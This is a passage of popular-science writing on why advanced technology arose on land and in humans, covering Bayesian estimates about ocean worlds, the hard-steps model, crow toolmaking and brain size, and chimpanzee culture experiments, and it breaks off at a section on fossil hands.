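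Suppose that for every ocean world suitable for technological life there are r suitable worlds with land. Let A be the chance that technology arises on a land world while it remains habitable, and B the same chance for an ocean world. Bayes's theorem, the rule for working out probabilities given some piece of evidence, then gives the chance that a technological species lives on land:

P = rA / (rA + B)

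The chances A and B both have the form 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which technology arises and t is the time available. Humans took about 4 billion years to appear, so Lingam and colleagues set λ at roughly 0.25 per billion years for both land and ocean worlds. They allow 10 billion years for land worlds and 1 billion for ocean worlds. They estimate one potential land world for every hundred stars and about a hundred ocean worlds for every star, so r is one in 10,000.

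With these inputs, A is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 0.92, and B is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 0.22. The top of the fraction is 0.000092 and the bottom is about 0.22. P is therefore about 0.0004, which means about one technological species in 2,400 would live on land.

The rate λ is a guess based on a single success, which observer selection makes a poor guide, but it hardly matters. If technology almost never arises, P is about one in 1,000, and if it is nearly certain, P is about one in 10,000. The other inputs matter much more:

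| Change to the inputs | Chance that a technological species lives on land |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,400 |
| Technology arises about 2,700 times more slowly in oceans | 1 in 2 |
| Only worlds with surface oceans count, with as much time as land worlds | 2 in 9 |

The last row weakens the puzzle most. Nearly all the ocean worlds in the estimate are small bodies with oceans under a crust of ice, like Jupiter's moon Europa. Without them, there are only about 3.5 ocean worlds for every land world, so it is not surprising that we live on land. The odds of thousands to one come mostly from icy moons, so we can learn little about dolphins from them.

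Lingam and colleagues offer three explanations, any of which would make humans typical, rather than concluding that we are a fluke. Technology might arise at least a thousand times more slowly in oceans, oceans might stay suitable for a much shorter time, or very few oceans might be suitable at all. They doubt the second, because the suitable period would have to shrink to about a million years. For the third, they point to shortages of oxygen, phosphorus and usable energy. The formula cannot show which explanation is right.

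It can, however, show how much our living on land should shift someone's opinion. If technology never arises in oceans, a technological species is certain to live on land. If it arises there as easily as on land, the chance of living on land is one in 2,400 on the paper's inputs, so our living on land favours the first view by 2,400 to 1. Without the icy worlds, the ratio falls to 4.5 to 1, which is mild evidence. Both figures assume that we can treat ourselves as a random pick from all technological species.

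Apart from the lack of fire, oceans might be worse places for technology for physical reasons. Water is about 800 times denser than air, so an animal needs roughly 800 times as much energy to overcome drag at the same speed. Even in pure water it can see only about 80 metres, over a thousand times less than in clear air. Some biologists think that seeing far ahead on land favoured animals that could plan. Dolphins have large brains despite these handicaps, but they are imperfect evidence about ocean worlds because their ancestors were land mammals, so a planet without land could not have produced them in the same way. Octopuses are a better guide to what such a planet might contain because their ancestors never left the sea.

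### Whether intelligence came late by chance

Oxygen also bears on why technology took so long to appear. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans evolved about halfway through the Sun's life of some 10 billion years. The speed of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so Carter considered how long intelligent observers usually take to evolve. If they usually took much less time than a star lasts, we should have appeared early. If they took about as long, the match would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third explanation, that they usually take far longer, so most planets run out of time and observers tend to appear late on the few where they evolve at all. His idea became the "hard steps" model, which helped inspire Hanson's Great Filter.

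The model also gives a rough estimate of the number of steps. If n equally hard steps must all happen before a planet becomes uninhabitable, the planets that succeed finish the last one, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. That is halfway through for one step and 80 per cent of the way through for four. In newer models of Earth's climate, life, or at least land plants, lasts only another 1 to 1.9 billion years. That puts us 70 to 80 per cent of the way through, which fits roughly two to four steps.

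Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question the assumption that nothing could have delayed evolution. Earth's surface was unfit for humans for most of its history, and earlier still it was unfit for some of our ancestors. Complex life may have evolved fairly readily each time conditions allowed, but those conditions took billions of years to develop. If so, the date when complex life appeared shows when conditions became suitable, not how hard it was for complex life to evolve. Balbi and Frank's threshold for fire would be one such condition.

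Mills and colleagues also need to explain why the supposed hard steps, such as the origin of complex cells or of humans, seem to have happened only once. They suggest that other instances may have died out and left no trace, or that the first species to succeed may have taken the available opportunities and shut out later ones. For example, several hominins might have evolved humanlike intelligence, and our species might have driven the rest to extinction, although researchers dispute whether it did so to the Neanderthals. They claim to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

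Their account explains why there was no technology a billion years ago better than it explains why dolphins have none now. Dolphins breathe the same air as we do and had large brains before there were hominins, so neither a shortage of oxygen nor competition from humans can have held them back for most of that time. The same idea explains dolphins better when applied to their habitat, because fire became possible on land but never in the sea, and dolphins' ancestors had left the land tens of millions of years before their brains grew large.

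## Crows and parrots: toolmaking with beaks and long parental care

Crows and parrots live on land, where fires can burn, so they don't face the chemical barrier that rules out metalworking for dolphins. They can grip with their beaks and feet, and their parents feed them, for about a year in at least one species, the New Caledonian crow. New Caledonian crows make more kinds of tool than any whale or dolphin, but no bird has developed anything like advanced technology.

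### What a beak can make

New Caledonian crows live on only two islands in the South Pacific and use tools to get small prey out of wood and vegetation. *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template* (Smirnova, Bulgakova and colleagues, 2024) lists straight sticks, hooked twigs, and strips torn from the barbed leaves of pandanus trees. The most elaborate strips narrow in up to four steps, which makes them both sturdy and pointed, according to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*. In 2012, biologists knew of no animals other than humans and these crows that made and used hooks, according to *Population Genetic Structure and Colonisation History of the Tool-Using New Caledonian Crow*.

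*Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* reports that four of eight captive crows joined short pieces into a tool long enough to reach food that no single piece could reach. One of the four made tools of three and four pieces when it needed them. Apart from humans, only a few captive great apes had done anything similar.

Crows can also use one tool to get another. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, tested seven captive crows on tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, crows in a later study planned such a sequence up to three steps ahead, even though they could not see one part of the problem from another.

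A beak can therefore do much of what a hand does, including cutting, trimming and fitting pieces together. A bird can also hold a twig down with its foot while working on it with its beak, which a dolphin cannot do. Birds are probably limited more by force than by dexterity, because making stone tools takes hard, precise blows and a flying animal has to stay light. Their work with twigs and leaves takes little force, so it is hard to judge how much this limits them. In these experiments, the crows used tools to fetch or extend other tools, not to shape them.

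Other birds can use tools but rarely do. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* lists rooks, Eurasian jays, Goffin's cockatoos and greater vasa parrots among the species that make or use them. But *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the crow family, names only two habitual tool users, the New Caledonian crow and the Hawaiian crow, which is extinct in the wild. Rooks solve tool problems in captivity, but nobody has seen them use tools in the wild. Their beaks and brains are evidently good enough, so the more likely explanation is that wild rooks have little use for tools.

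### What crows can make without a teacher

New Caledonian crows can start making tools without adults to learn from. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes young crows that researchers raised in captivity. All of them made and used tools, including those that had never met an adult of their species or seen a person demonstrate. The researchers concluded that wild adults might not have learned their skill from others.

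Miller and colleagues report that young New Caledonian crows begin to wander outside the nest at 25 or 26 days old. About a week later, they start making movements that look like tool use, and they make more of them each week. Young ravens handle objects about as much, but mostly to hide them, while the crows more often insert one object into another. New Caledonian crows therefore seem to inherit a tendency to poke things into holes.

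Teaching still made a difference. The biologist Ben Kenward and colleagues had human foster parents show some young crows how to use tools. Those crows spent more time handling tools than the others, and their foster parents influenced which objects they chose. The sample was only four birds.

Parents may matter more for pandanus tools. Captive adults that were already good with sticks but had never made pandanus tools did not make any when researchers gave them the leaves. In the wild, young crows that learn to make these tools have at least one parent that makes them. The young try out their parents' discarded tools at two to six months old, and take a year or more to reach adult skill.

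Young crows might learn to make tools by remembering the shape of a parent's discarded tool and reproducing it, without copying the parent's movements. In *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, crows learned that pieces of card of a certain size earned a reward. Later, with no examples in view and no reward for getting the size right, they tore new card into pieces of about the right relative size. One crow, Emma, trimmed pieces that were too long. Smirnova and colleagues found that hooded crows, which don't habitually use tools, can also reproduce objects from memory, so the ability alone doesn't create a toolmaking tradition.

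Researchers disagree about whether the crows have traditions. Crows in different regions make different tools, which some biologists regard as evidence of culture. But *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows* reports an experiment in which the properties of the raw material affected how crows made hooked sticks, so some regional differences may come from the plants. Differences in plants don't explain why captive adults with pandanus leaves made no tools. These crows may have needed to see the tools made, or they may have been too old to start, since some researchers suspect that crows learn toolmaking best early in life.

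### Small brains with many neurons

Bird brains are small but densely packed with neurons. According to *Bird brains*, the brains of parrots and songbirds (which include crows) hold about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. A larger share of those neurons is in the forebrain, including the pallium, the bird counterpart of the mammalian cortex. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

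Brain size is therefore a poor way to compare a crow with a monkey. But neuron counts don't fully explain Güntürkün's claim that a bird's 10-gram brain can match a chimpanzee's 400-gram one. With twice the neuron density of a primate brain, the bird's brain would have as many neurons as a primate brain of about 20 grams, and the chimpanzee would still have well over ten times as many. Either the number of neurons is not what matters most, or the tests don't reveal what the chimpanzee's extra neurons do.

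Neuron counts may also overstate what bird brains can do compared with mammal brains. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack the type of neuron whose long fibres link distant parts of a mammal's brain, so they may need more neurons to do the same work.

Brain size is more useful for comparing birds with each other. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that species with larger brains, in absolute terms or for their body size, invent more behaviours, as do species with more neurons in the pallium.

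### How a young animal can afford a large brain

If larger brains are so useful, we might expect more species to have them. van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, argue that the difficulty comes early in life. Their parental provisioning hypothesis has five steps:

1. A brain needs a steady supply of energy, even when the animal is starving. An interruption during growth can do lasting damage.
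2. A developing brain uses more energy per gram than a mature one, because it is forming and removing connections.
3. The benefits come late. A brain works poorly until it has grown and the animal has practised using it. Meanwhile the young animal is inexperienced, often small, and usually gives way to adults, so it finds less food.
4. A young animal that had to feed itself would therefore use more energy than it could find until about adulthood. The larger its brain, the worse the shortfall.
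5. If parents or helpers cover the shortfall, the species can evolve a larger brain. If nobody does, it may stay small-brained even where a larger brain would help the adults.

Brain growth fits this account. While parents provide for a young animal, a 10 per cent gain in its body weight comes with a gain of nearly 10 per cent in brain weight. Once the parents stop providing, the same gain in body weight adds only about 2 per cent to brain weight in mammals and in birds that feed their chicks in the nest.

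Some birds, such as chickens, find their own food from hatching. They hatch with more developed brains than birds fed in the nest, but their brains then grow more slowly and are smaller for their body size in adulthood. Nest-fed chicks finish growing their brains by the time they leave the nest, and their parents provide all the food for that growth.

Brain growth may slow because parents stop providing food, or parents may stop feeding once the brain has finished growing. The timing alone fits both explanations. Comparisons between species help, because they show whether parents that provide more have offspring with larger adult brains.

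### Evidence from thousands of species

The biologist Michael Griesser, van Schaik and colleagues compared 1,176 bird species in the study announced in the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Clever birds need caring parents* (2023). They measured provisioning by whether parents feed their chicks, how long they feed them, how many eggs they lay, and how large the eggs are for the parent's size. Larger-brained species fed their young for longer and laid fewer, larger eggs. The team then compared how much of the variation in relative brain size different sets of traits could explain:

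| Traits in the statistical model | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Parental provisioning | 50 per cent |
| Ecology and social life | 38 per cent |
| Both together | 57 per cent |

Adding provisioning to a model that already included ecology and social life raised the share by 19 percentage points, while adding ecology and social life to a model that already included provisioning raised it by only 7. In the combined model, social traits such as group size made no detectable difference.

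Provisioning may look like a stronger influence than social life partly because it is easier to measure, as van Schaik and colleagues acknowledge. The influence could also run both ways, since cleverer parents may be better at finding food for their chicks. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, analysed 1,886 species and also found that species whose chicks are fed in the nest had larger brains. But they found that how and where birds forage had a strong effect as well.

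Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, extended the test to 2,580 vertebrate species, using newborn size as a measure of what parents provide before birth or hatching. Their estimates imply that, among birds with the same adult weight, species with hatchlings twice as heavy have brains about 27 per cent larger. The figure for mammals is about 22 per cent. In most fish the effect is close to zero, and in fish, amphibians and reptiles that abandon their eggs, newborn size and brain size did not evolve together.

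Warmer species also had larger brains, and newborn size affected brain size more in warmer animals. A cold-blooded animal that started feeding its young would therefore not necessarily evolve a large brain.

The hypothesis concerns vertebrates, so octopuses, which grow large brains without parental feeding, don't contradict it. The evidence is strongest for birds and mammals.

### Feeding young birds and teaching them

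Uomini, Fairlie and colleagues (2020), in *Extended parenting and the evolution of cognition*, argue that a long association with parents gives young animals both food for a growing brain and teaching in how to use it. They found that crows and their relatives had larger bodies, longer development, longer parenting and larger brains for their size than other perching birds, the large order that includes songbirds. Because this largely compares one family with the rest of the order, it can't show which of the family's traits led to the others.

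The same team also watched two species in the wild. One, the Siberian jay, can stay with a family group for up to four years, and some groups include young from other families. The team tested whether young jays could learn to recognise a predator and to open a puzzle box for food. Those that stayed longer with their own parents learned faster by watching them, and were more likely to survive and start a family, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Extended Parenting Helps Young Birds Grow Smarter* (2020). But they also got more food from their parents, so we can't tell whether feeding or teaching helped them survive.

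New Caledonian crows can stay with their parents for up to three years. Adults feed the young while using tools, and let them watch from close by and even steal the tools. Food and learning are linked here too, because a young crow can get by with a year of poor toolmaking only if someone else is feeding it. Hunt, Holzhaider and Gray, in *Prolonged Parental Feeding in Tool-Using New Caledonian Crows*, point out that the few birds with extremely long parental feeding tend to forage in ways that take a lot of learning.

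Evidence that parental feeding supports large brains comes from thousands of species, but there is much less evidence for teaching, and it concerns particular skills more than general intelligence. Young crows make stick tools without being taught. Ravens tested at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old did not improve with age, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, so their general abilities seem to develop early.

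Young birds can also learn from birds other than their parents. Great tits get only brief parental care, but researchers at the University of California, Davis, and their colleagues found that young ones could learn to solve food puzzles from their siblings. *Siblings and nonparental adults provide alternative pathways to cultural inheritance* identifies adults other than the parents as another source. So if birds accumulate little knowledge, a lack of parental teaching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

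### Why crows' tools have not led to technology

In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, copying rarely caught on in animals that were very good at learning alone. New Caledonian crows may be in a similar position, because a crow that can make a useful stick tool without help has little to gain from copying another crow's.

Pandanus tools are the most likely exception. The wide, narrow and stepped designs seem to have diverged from a single original, according to *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. If so, crows have modified a design over generations, but they don't necessarily have cumulative culture, which researchers have tested for more directly in chimpanzees.

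Young crows may also have too few teachers to choose from, a factor that mattered in the simulation. A young crow that learns mainly from its parents picks up their tool design, even if crows in the next valley use a better one.

Another possibility is that crows have little use for better tools. A stepped strip of leaf already gets grubs out, and a slightly better one might not help a crow raise more young. Rooks are able to use tools but don't in the wild, which suggests that need can matter more than ability. Crows' light bodies would also make it hard to break stone or carry enough wood to keep a fire going.

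We cannot yet tell which of these explanations matters most. A crow that cuts a pandanus tool leaves the tool's outline on the leaf, but these outlines go back only several years, so nobody can check whether the tools improved over centuries. Researchers could test the explanation about teachers by raising young crows among many adults with different pandanus designs and seeing whether the young crows adopt the best one. Researchers cannot vary the beak or the bird's weight in the same way, so the evidence about those will probably remain indirect.

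## Chimpanzees: hands and traditions, but little accumulated technology

Chimpanzees can grip with their hands and are strong enough to swing a heavy stone. They live on land in groups, and mothers look after their offspring for years, so the young have many adults to watch and plenty of time to practise. Chimpanzees have none of the obvious handicaps of octopuses, dolphins or crows, yet their most elaborate technology is a set of sticks, or a stone hammer and anvil.

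Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived some 6 million years ago. Armstrong could not use such a close relative as evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but the closeness helps here. Chimpanzees differ from people in fewer ways than dolphins or crows do, so there are fewer candidates for what made technology possible.

### Tools and traditions in the wild

Biologists have studied chimpanzees at more than 200 places in Africa, according to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*. *Human cumulative culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1999 comparison of seven long-term sites that found 39 behaviours field workers judged to be traditions, including ways of cracking nuts, inspecting parasites and clasping hands while grooming. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) reports that chimpanzees use about 20 types of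 tool, and as many as five to reach a single goal.

Chimpanzees in the Congo region use a strong stick to dig a tunnel to an underground termite nest. They then pull a long plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip, and thread it down the tunnel to fish for termites. The University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* describes this sequence.

Nut cracking takes even more skill. A chimpanzee puts a nut on a flat stone or root and hits it with a hammer. At Bossou, in Guinea, young chimpanzees first succeed between the ages of three and a half and six, and some chimpanzees in nut-cracking groups never do. The habit is almost confined to West Africa, although chimpanzees elsewhere have the same nuts and stones. *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* concludes that the environment alone can't explain the difference.

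### What would count as cumulative culture

Dean and colleagues propose three checks for claims of cumulative culture in wild animals. The animals must learn the behaviour from each other, so that genes and local conditions don't fully explain it. The behaviour must become more complex as it passes between animals many times. And the result should be something that no single animal could have invented. A growing list of separate habits doesn't count, because a group that learns to eat a tenth kind of fruit hasn't improved on an earlier behaviour.

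None of the reviewed claims passed all three checks. The primatologist Christophe Boesch had suggested that nut cracking developed in steps, from hitting nuts on the ground to using a stone hammer, then an anvil, then another stone to steady the anvil. That order is plausible, but nobody has seen one version give rise to the next. Archaeologists have found chimpanzee nut-cracking stones up to 4,300 years old, which suggests the technique has changed little since.

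Some researchers count a behaviour as cumulative culture if it improves as animals pass it on. Pigeons meet that standard. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes an experiment in which pairs of pigeons repeatedly flew home from an unfamiliar place. When experimenters kept replacing one member of a pair, the birds found efficient routes faster than fixed pairs or single birds did. But one pigeon could in principle have found the same route alone, whereas one person could not have developed a steam engine alone.

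### The zone of latent solutions

Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* that ape cultures consist largely or entirely of *latent solutions*, behaviours that an individual can work out for itself under the right conditions. A species' *zone of latent solutions* is everything its members could invent this way.

According to the theory, apes can still learn from others where to go and what to use, but only humans copy technique, which researchers call "know-how". A young chimpanzee that sees its mother fishing for termites may learn that the mound is worth visiting and that sticks are useful there. It then works out how to fish by trial and error.

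A latent solution is a behavior that can reappear without anyone copying the technique. *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* explains that these behaviors are not instincts, because they arise from genes, the environment and sometimes complex thinking.

If Tennie and colleagues are right, each chimpanzee reinvents a skill using its own abilities, so a group's best technique can never get far beyond what one chimpanzee could devise. A human apprentice can start from the best work of the previous generation.

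The main support comes from apes that reinvent wild behaviours in captivity. Wild chimpanzees in some places use sticks to scoop algae out of water. *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* reports that captive chimpanzees with no experience of scooping started doing it too. Gorillas have also reinvented a wild method of eating nettles. These cases show that apes don't need to copy others to acquire these skills. To find out whether apes can copy know-how, researchers need a skill that apes do not invent.

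### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If human technology comes from greater all-round intelligence, young children should beat apes at every kind of reasoning. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward moved between cups, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others tested social skills, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding a pointing gesture.

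| Group | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Chimpanzees | 68 per cent | 33 to 36 per cent |
| Orangutans | 59 per cent | 33 to 36 per cent |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills for learning from others, that these skills appear early in childhood, and that much of the rest of human thinking builds on them. They chose children too young for school, to limit the effect of teaching.

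Boesch and the psychologist David Leavens have objected that such comparisons do not separate the effects of species from those of upbringing. The children had grown up in families and were tested by an adult of their own species, while the apes lived in captivity and were tested by a human. A task that requires following a human's pointing finger partly measures experience with people. The objection applies mainly to the social tasks, where the children did better.

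The physical tests may miss real differences between chimpanzees and children, since they barely separate chimpanzees from macaques. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found largely similar results to those of apes, which have much larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that toddlers and chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world.

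The tests are also weak evidence about adults, because a child of two and a half has most of its mental development ahead, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

### The three-stage puzzle box

In 2012 Dean and another group of colleagues tested whether animals could build one solution on top of another. They gave a puzzle box to groups of nursery-school children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Pushing a door sideways released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to the best. Each stage required the one before it, so one member's progress gave the rest of the group something to build on.

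Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in 30 hours, and another four reached the middle stage. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours, and two reached the middle stage. The children had much less time with the box, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the last stage.

*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the children often imitated, taught and shared with one another, and that the researchers saw none of this behaviour in the animals. Children who received more of this help got further. Dean and colleagues concluded that these abilities together make accurate transmission, and therefore cumulative culture, possible.

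The children's groups differed from the animals' in too many ways for the experiment to show which ability mattered. Much of the teaching was spoken, so the experiment can't separate the effect of teaching from that of language. Children who were quick to learn may also have attracted more help. The experiment supports the claim that chimpanzees rarely pass on newly discovered multi-step solutions more strongly than it supports any explanation of why they rarely do.

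### A skill that chimpanzees learned but did not invent

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) looked for a skill beyond the zone of latent solutions in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. They gave 66 chimpanzees, in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, a puzzle box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open and put the ball into a hole in it. When the drawer slid back, the box released a few peanuts.

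The boxes stood in the enclosures for three months, with about 75 balls lying around each one. The chimpanzees wanted the peanuts enough that each group once broke off the lid, but none worked the drawer successfully. The boxes then stayed for another eight months, and caretakers never found a ball inside.

The researchers next trained one female from each group, out of sight of the others, in eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. After these females used the box in front of their groups, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill within two months. Each had been close by during at least nine successful attempts before managing it, and one, Rachel, learned after exactly nine. Renate, a chimpanzee who never learned, was close by during 406.

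Chimpanzees that had seen more successes learned sooner. At the lowest plausible estimate, each success a chimpanzee watched increased its learning rate by 46.1 per cent of the rate at which it would have learned alone. By that estimate, a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn about 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none. The share of learning that came from watching others is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 18.5 to 100 per cent of cases.

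Van Leeuwen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they cannot easily invent, but they left open whether the animals copied the technique. The chimpanzees might have learned only that the balls and the drawer mattered, and worked out the rest. The set-up also changed for the second phase, when the box hung on the fence of the indoor quarters and an experimenter supplied the rewards. Both groups had a trained female, so the experiment did not test whether the new set-up alone would have helped.

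### Bumblebees pass a similar test

On the day that study appeared, the biologist Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result in bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to reach sugar solution. The first bees took two days each to train, and would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Untrained bees then foraged alongside trained ones.

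| | Chimpanzees | Bumblebees |
|---|---|---|
| Time without a trained animal | About 1,980 hours per group | 36 hours for two colonies, 72 for a third |
| Animals that solved the box alone | None | None |
| Time with a trained animal | 78 hours per group | Up to 13.3 hours per bee |
| Animals that then learned | 14 | 5 of 15 |

The bees may not have needed to imitate their partners. All five learners had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and none of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned the task. A bee following close behind a squeezing partner would make the same movement and reach the sugar soon afterwards. It could connect the movement with the sugar without understanding the box or intending to copy.

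If an insect can learn from others what it fails to invent, that ability can't require a large brain, and it can't be enough for cumulative culture. Bridges and colleagues note that bumblebee colonies in temperate regions usually die out each year, leaving only young queens with little chance to learn from experienced bees. Most of any knowledge a colony gained would disappear with it. Chimpanzee groups last for generations, so this doesn't explain why they have accumulated little technology.

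In both experiments, people invented the solution and taught it to the first animals. The results show that a difficult skill can spread once one animal has it, but not that the animals would invent such skills or improve them. The demonstrations were also unusually plentiful. One of the trained chimpanzees, Pippa, worked the box 3,453 times, and a wild chimpanzee that discovers something useful is unlikely to give its neighbours so many chances to see it.

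### Nuts, toolsets and migrating females

*Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated* (Koops and colleagues, 2022) reports similar tests with real foods at Seringbara in Guinea, where chimpanzees don't crack nuts, although some of their neighbours do. The researchers put out palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit, nuts already cracked, and another kind of nut with stones. Groups of chimpanzees visited 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but none cracked a nut.

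This fits the view that chimpanzees learn nut cracking from each other. Critics replied that these animals may not have wanted the nuts, since many did not eat the ones already opened. The captive evidence is also mixed. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* reports that none of its chimpanzees cracked nuts with tools, but that a chimpanzee called Mawa did so in an earlier study without any demonstration. The researchers in that study suspected that Mawa had done it before. A single inventor would show that the skill lies within the zone of latent solutions, so the dispute depends heavily on Mawa, whose past experience is uncertain.

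Chimpanzees' perishable tools leave no historical record, so Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, used genes to reconstruct that history. They gathered genetic markers of past migration between groups and records of foraging behaviour from 35 sites across Africa. They sorted the behaviours by whether they need no tool, a simple tool, or a set of tools used in sequence.

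Toolsets were the behaviours most strongly associated with past contact between populations that are now far apart, as we would expect if chimpanzees rarely invent toolsets and mostly get them from one another. Females probably spread them, because they move to new communities when they mature, while males stay. Where one site had a toolset and another had only a simpler version of it, the genetic markers also tended to link the two sites, which suggests that chimpanzees built the toolset by adding to the simpler tool.

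Migrating females carry genes as well as habits, so an inherited tendency could spread along the same routes. But it would not obviously favour toolsets over simple tools, so the pattern is better evidence for learning. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody has watched a female bring a toolset to a new community. The method also can't show that one chimpanzee couldn't have invented a toolset alone. Gunasekaram and colleagues describe only a few instances of cumulative culture, and say that it remained at an early stage because chimpanzee groups have limited contact with each other.

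### Why so little accumulates

General intelligence probably explains part of the gap, but it is hard to say how much. Laland and Seed conclude that no single ability found only in humans accounts for our mental performance. People are unusually good at many things that other animals also do, and these abilities strengthen one another. Even so, children working alone are no better at making tools than other flexible tool users until they are eight or nine, when they can bend a wire into a hook, a task a crow has also solved.

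By eight or nine, children have also absorbed years of culture. MacLean (2016) therefore separates the question of how culture has changed human thinking from the question of how humans became so cultural. MacLean quotes the view, which nobody could ethically test, that people who grew up without culture would have mental skills not very different from those of other great apes. If that is right, much of what makes adults seem more intelligent than chimpanzees comes from accumulated knowledge, so it can't explain how the accumulation began.

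Chimpanzees also tend to keep a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers trained chimpanzees to get food from a box by a laborious method, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that watched a skilled animal switched. Afterwards, most of them could combine parts of what they had learned.

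Children are more willing than chimpanzees to change methods. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, tested 167 American children aged three to five, and most switched to a better method after seeing it. But 85 per cent of those who switched went back to the old method at least once. Reluctance to change slows improvement, and chimpanzees seem more reluctant than children, but the difference looks like one of degree.

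Children and chimpanzees differ more in how they imitate. When a demonstrator taps a box pointlessly before raking out a reward, children copy the tap and chimpanzees leave it out. Leaving it out makes more sense with a simple box, but in many human techniques nobody can see why a step matters, so a learner who drops steps that seem useless may drop an essential one.

If Boyd and Richerson are right about when accurate copying is useful, imitation and teaching might still be results of complex technology more than causes of it. Simple technology can improve without either. Dean and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made paper aeroplanes in a chain, each learning from those before. The planes flew further over time whether people watched others, were taught, or only saw the finished planes. However, the volunteers were adults with years of cultural experience, and one person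 could invent a paper aeroplane.

Language would make teaching more accurate and let people plan together, discuss a failed attempt, and describe a tool that nobody present has seen. No experiment here can isolate its effect, because no other species has a comparable ability. Chimpanzees spread many techniques without language, including some that use several tools in sequence.

Tolerance and contact with other groups may matter as much as any mental skill for accumulating technology. In the cultural brain simulation, runaway culture required access to varied teachers, and nearly all of a chimpanzee's teachers live in its own community. Within the community, a dominant animal can keep others away from a food source. Each user of the Zambian box had to leave to fetch another ball, so the skill may have spread more easily than it would at a site one animal could guard. Gunasekaram and colleagues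 propose that early humans began moving between groups much more than chimpanzees do, and came to depend on exchanging knowledge.

The chimpanzee's hand is good enough for sticks, hammers and brush-tipped probes, so it cannot explain why those tools have improved so little. The hand may matter more for shaping stone, because a short thumb makes a firm, precise grip difficult. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports an experiment with four chimpanzees from the Zambian sanctuary. They had failed to make stone flakes by themselves in six hours, and they did not learn to under any of six social-learning conditions. They may not have understood what to do, or may not have been able to strike accurately enough. Even people develop the physical skill to make stone tools very slowly, so a short experiment with four animals can't show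 what a chimpanzee's hand could do after years of practice.

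## Fossil hands: whether dexterity came before large brains

Chimpanzees' hands are good enough for using sticks and hammers, but may not be good enough for chipping sharp tools from stone. Dated fossils can help show when hominins' hands became good enough. If that happened long before hominin brains grew, then the hands can't have depended on large brains, and a lack of good hands can't explain the long wait for farming and metalworking that followed.

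### What makes a hand dexterous

People hold a needle or a stone flake by pressing the pad of the thumb flat against the pads of the fingers. Living apes can't do this efficiently, and usually press the thumb against the side of a finger instead. This is partly because their thumbs are short relative to their fingers, so the tips don't meet easily.

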